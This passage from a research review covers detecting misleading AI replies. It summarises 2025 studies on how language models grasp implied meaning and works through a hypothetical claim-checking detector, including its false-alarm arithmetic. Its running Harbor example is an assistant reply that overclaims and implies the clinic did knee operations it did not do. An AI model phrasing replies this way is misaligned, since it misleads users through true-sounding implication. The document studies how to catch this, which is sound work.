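The step of writing out a listener's conclusion depends on how well a model understands implied meaning. Two studies from 2025 tried to improve that understanding, one with prompts and the other with training.

Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025), in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, added a summary of a linguistic theory to the prompt and told the model to reason accordingly. One version summarised Grice's account of conversation, and another summarised Relevance Theory, which holds that listeners look for an interpretation informative enough to be worth the effort of working it out. On 520 multiple-choice questions about short scenes, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 87.7% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning to 94.0% with the summary of Grice and 93.5% with the summary of Relevance Theory.

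The content of the summary seems to matter. GPT-4o was 90.2% accurate when told to follow "the Gricean theory" and 90.0% accurate when told to follow a made-up theory, with neither theory explained. With a full explanation of the made-up theory, its accuracy fell to 86.9%.

The summary of Grice had no clear benefit on the questions most relevant to misleading replies. In one, Henry has been watching television. He turns it off and picks up a textbook just before his mother comes in and asks what he has been doing. He answers, "Reading." GPT-4o scored 97% on questions in this category both with the summary and with a prompt that asked only for the answer. As in Arai and Ren's test, the model only had to choose from a list of interpretations.

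In *Understand the Implication*, Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues (2025) trained small models on indirect answers to yes-or-no questions. For example, if someone asks "Can you make a cake?" and the reply is "Can birds fly?", the implied answer is yes. They trained some models on only the correct label, and others on the label and a written explanation of how to reach it.

For Gemma-2-2B, explanations raised F1 on Circa, an existing collection of indirect answers, from 79.2 to 90.9. Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model without this training, scored 94.1. Explanations also raised F1 from 19.0 to 44.3 on a test of presupposition that wasn't part of the training, though that score is still low.

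The benefit of explanations depended on the training method. They slightly lowered Gemma's F1 on Circa, from 83.8 to 81.5, in preference training, where the model learns to favour a good response over a bad one. A good explanation also didn't guarantee a correct answer, since a judge model considered the reasoning correct in 29% of the best model's errors.

These exchanges resemble dialogue more than political claims do, but they are short, and the implied answer is always yes or no. When the user in the Harbor example asks whether the clinic is good for knee surgery, a model trained on them might work out that the reply means "yes". It would be more useful to identify the specific false belief that Harbor did knee operations last year.

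### The Harbor reply with both steps

With both extra steps, a detector would check four claims in the Harbor reply.

| Claim | Stated or implied | What the records show | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbor is on Mill Street. | Stated | The same address | Supported |
| Harbor is the leading clinic for knees. | Stated | No ranking | Overclaimed |
| Harbor had no deaths from knee surgery last year. | Stated | No deaths | Supported |
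| Harbor did knee operations last year. | Implied | No knee operations | Refuted |

If $A$ is the set of stated claims and $Q$ the set of implied ones, the score is

$$\frac{\text{supported claims in } A \cup Q}{|A \cup Q|} = \frac{2}{4} = 50\%$$

A detector without these steps scores the same reply 100% if it drops opinions and 67% if it counts them as unsupported. The verdicts are more useful than the percentage because they show how to correct the reply. The assistant should remove the praise or say whose opinion it is, and tell the user that Harbor did no knee operations last year.

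The detector has to count each implied conclusion once, even if several sentences suggest it. "The leading clinic for knees" also implies that Harbor operates on knees, so a detector that counts every implication separately could list the same false conclusion twice and lower the score to 40%. The detector must also be able to mark a sentence as both true and misleading. For example, the sentence about deaths contributes one supported claim and one refuted claim.

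This combined detector is hypothetical. TRACER comes closest to the second step, but it works on political claims and doesn't separately check whether praise goes beyond the evidence. SmoothScore does check wording, but in research reports. None of the tests described here measured both steps on an assistant's replies to a user.

### The cost of inventing implications

A detector that writes out implications will sometimes invent ones that no reasonable listener would draw. Suppose Harbor did 200 knee operations last year without a death, and the assistant says:

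> "Harbor Clinic is on Mill Street. It did 200 knee operations last year. None of those patients died in surgery."

The records support all three claims. But the detector might add "Harbor is safer than other clinics" and "Harbor can take new patients now", which the records neither support nor contradict. If it counts these as errors, an accurate and helpful reply scores 60% (3 out of 5).

The detector could avoid this by flagging an implied claim only if the evidence contradicts it. The accurate reply would then pass, and the original Harbor reply would still fail. But it would miss some misleading replies when the records are incomplete. If the records listed deaths but not the number of operations, nothing would contradict "Harbor did knee operations last year", and the claim would pass even though the assistant had no evidence for it.

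A detector that processes only part of a reply can also raise false alarms. If the assistant adds "but then it did no knee operations" to the sentence about deaths, a detector using only the first half would flag an implication that the second half cancels. The detector should therefore generate implications from the whole reply and the user's question.

Even a small error rate for each implication adds up. If a detector writes out *k* implications for an accurate reply and wrongly flags each with probability *r*, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

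$$1 - (1-r)^k$$

If a detector wrongly flags 5% of accurate implications and its errors are independent, it will flag 14% of accurate replies when it checks three implications per reply and 40% when it checks ten. If 10 of 1,000 replies imply something false and the other 990 are accurate, a detector that writes three implications for each reply and catches 8 of the 10 would also flag about 141 accurate replies. Only about 5% of its alarms would be correct.

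For at least half of its alarms to be correct, the detector could flag no more than 8 of the 990 accurate replies. With three implications per reply, it would have to wrongly flag fewer than 3 in every 1,000 implications.
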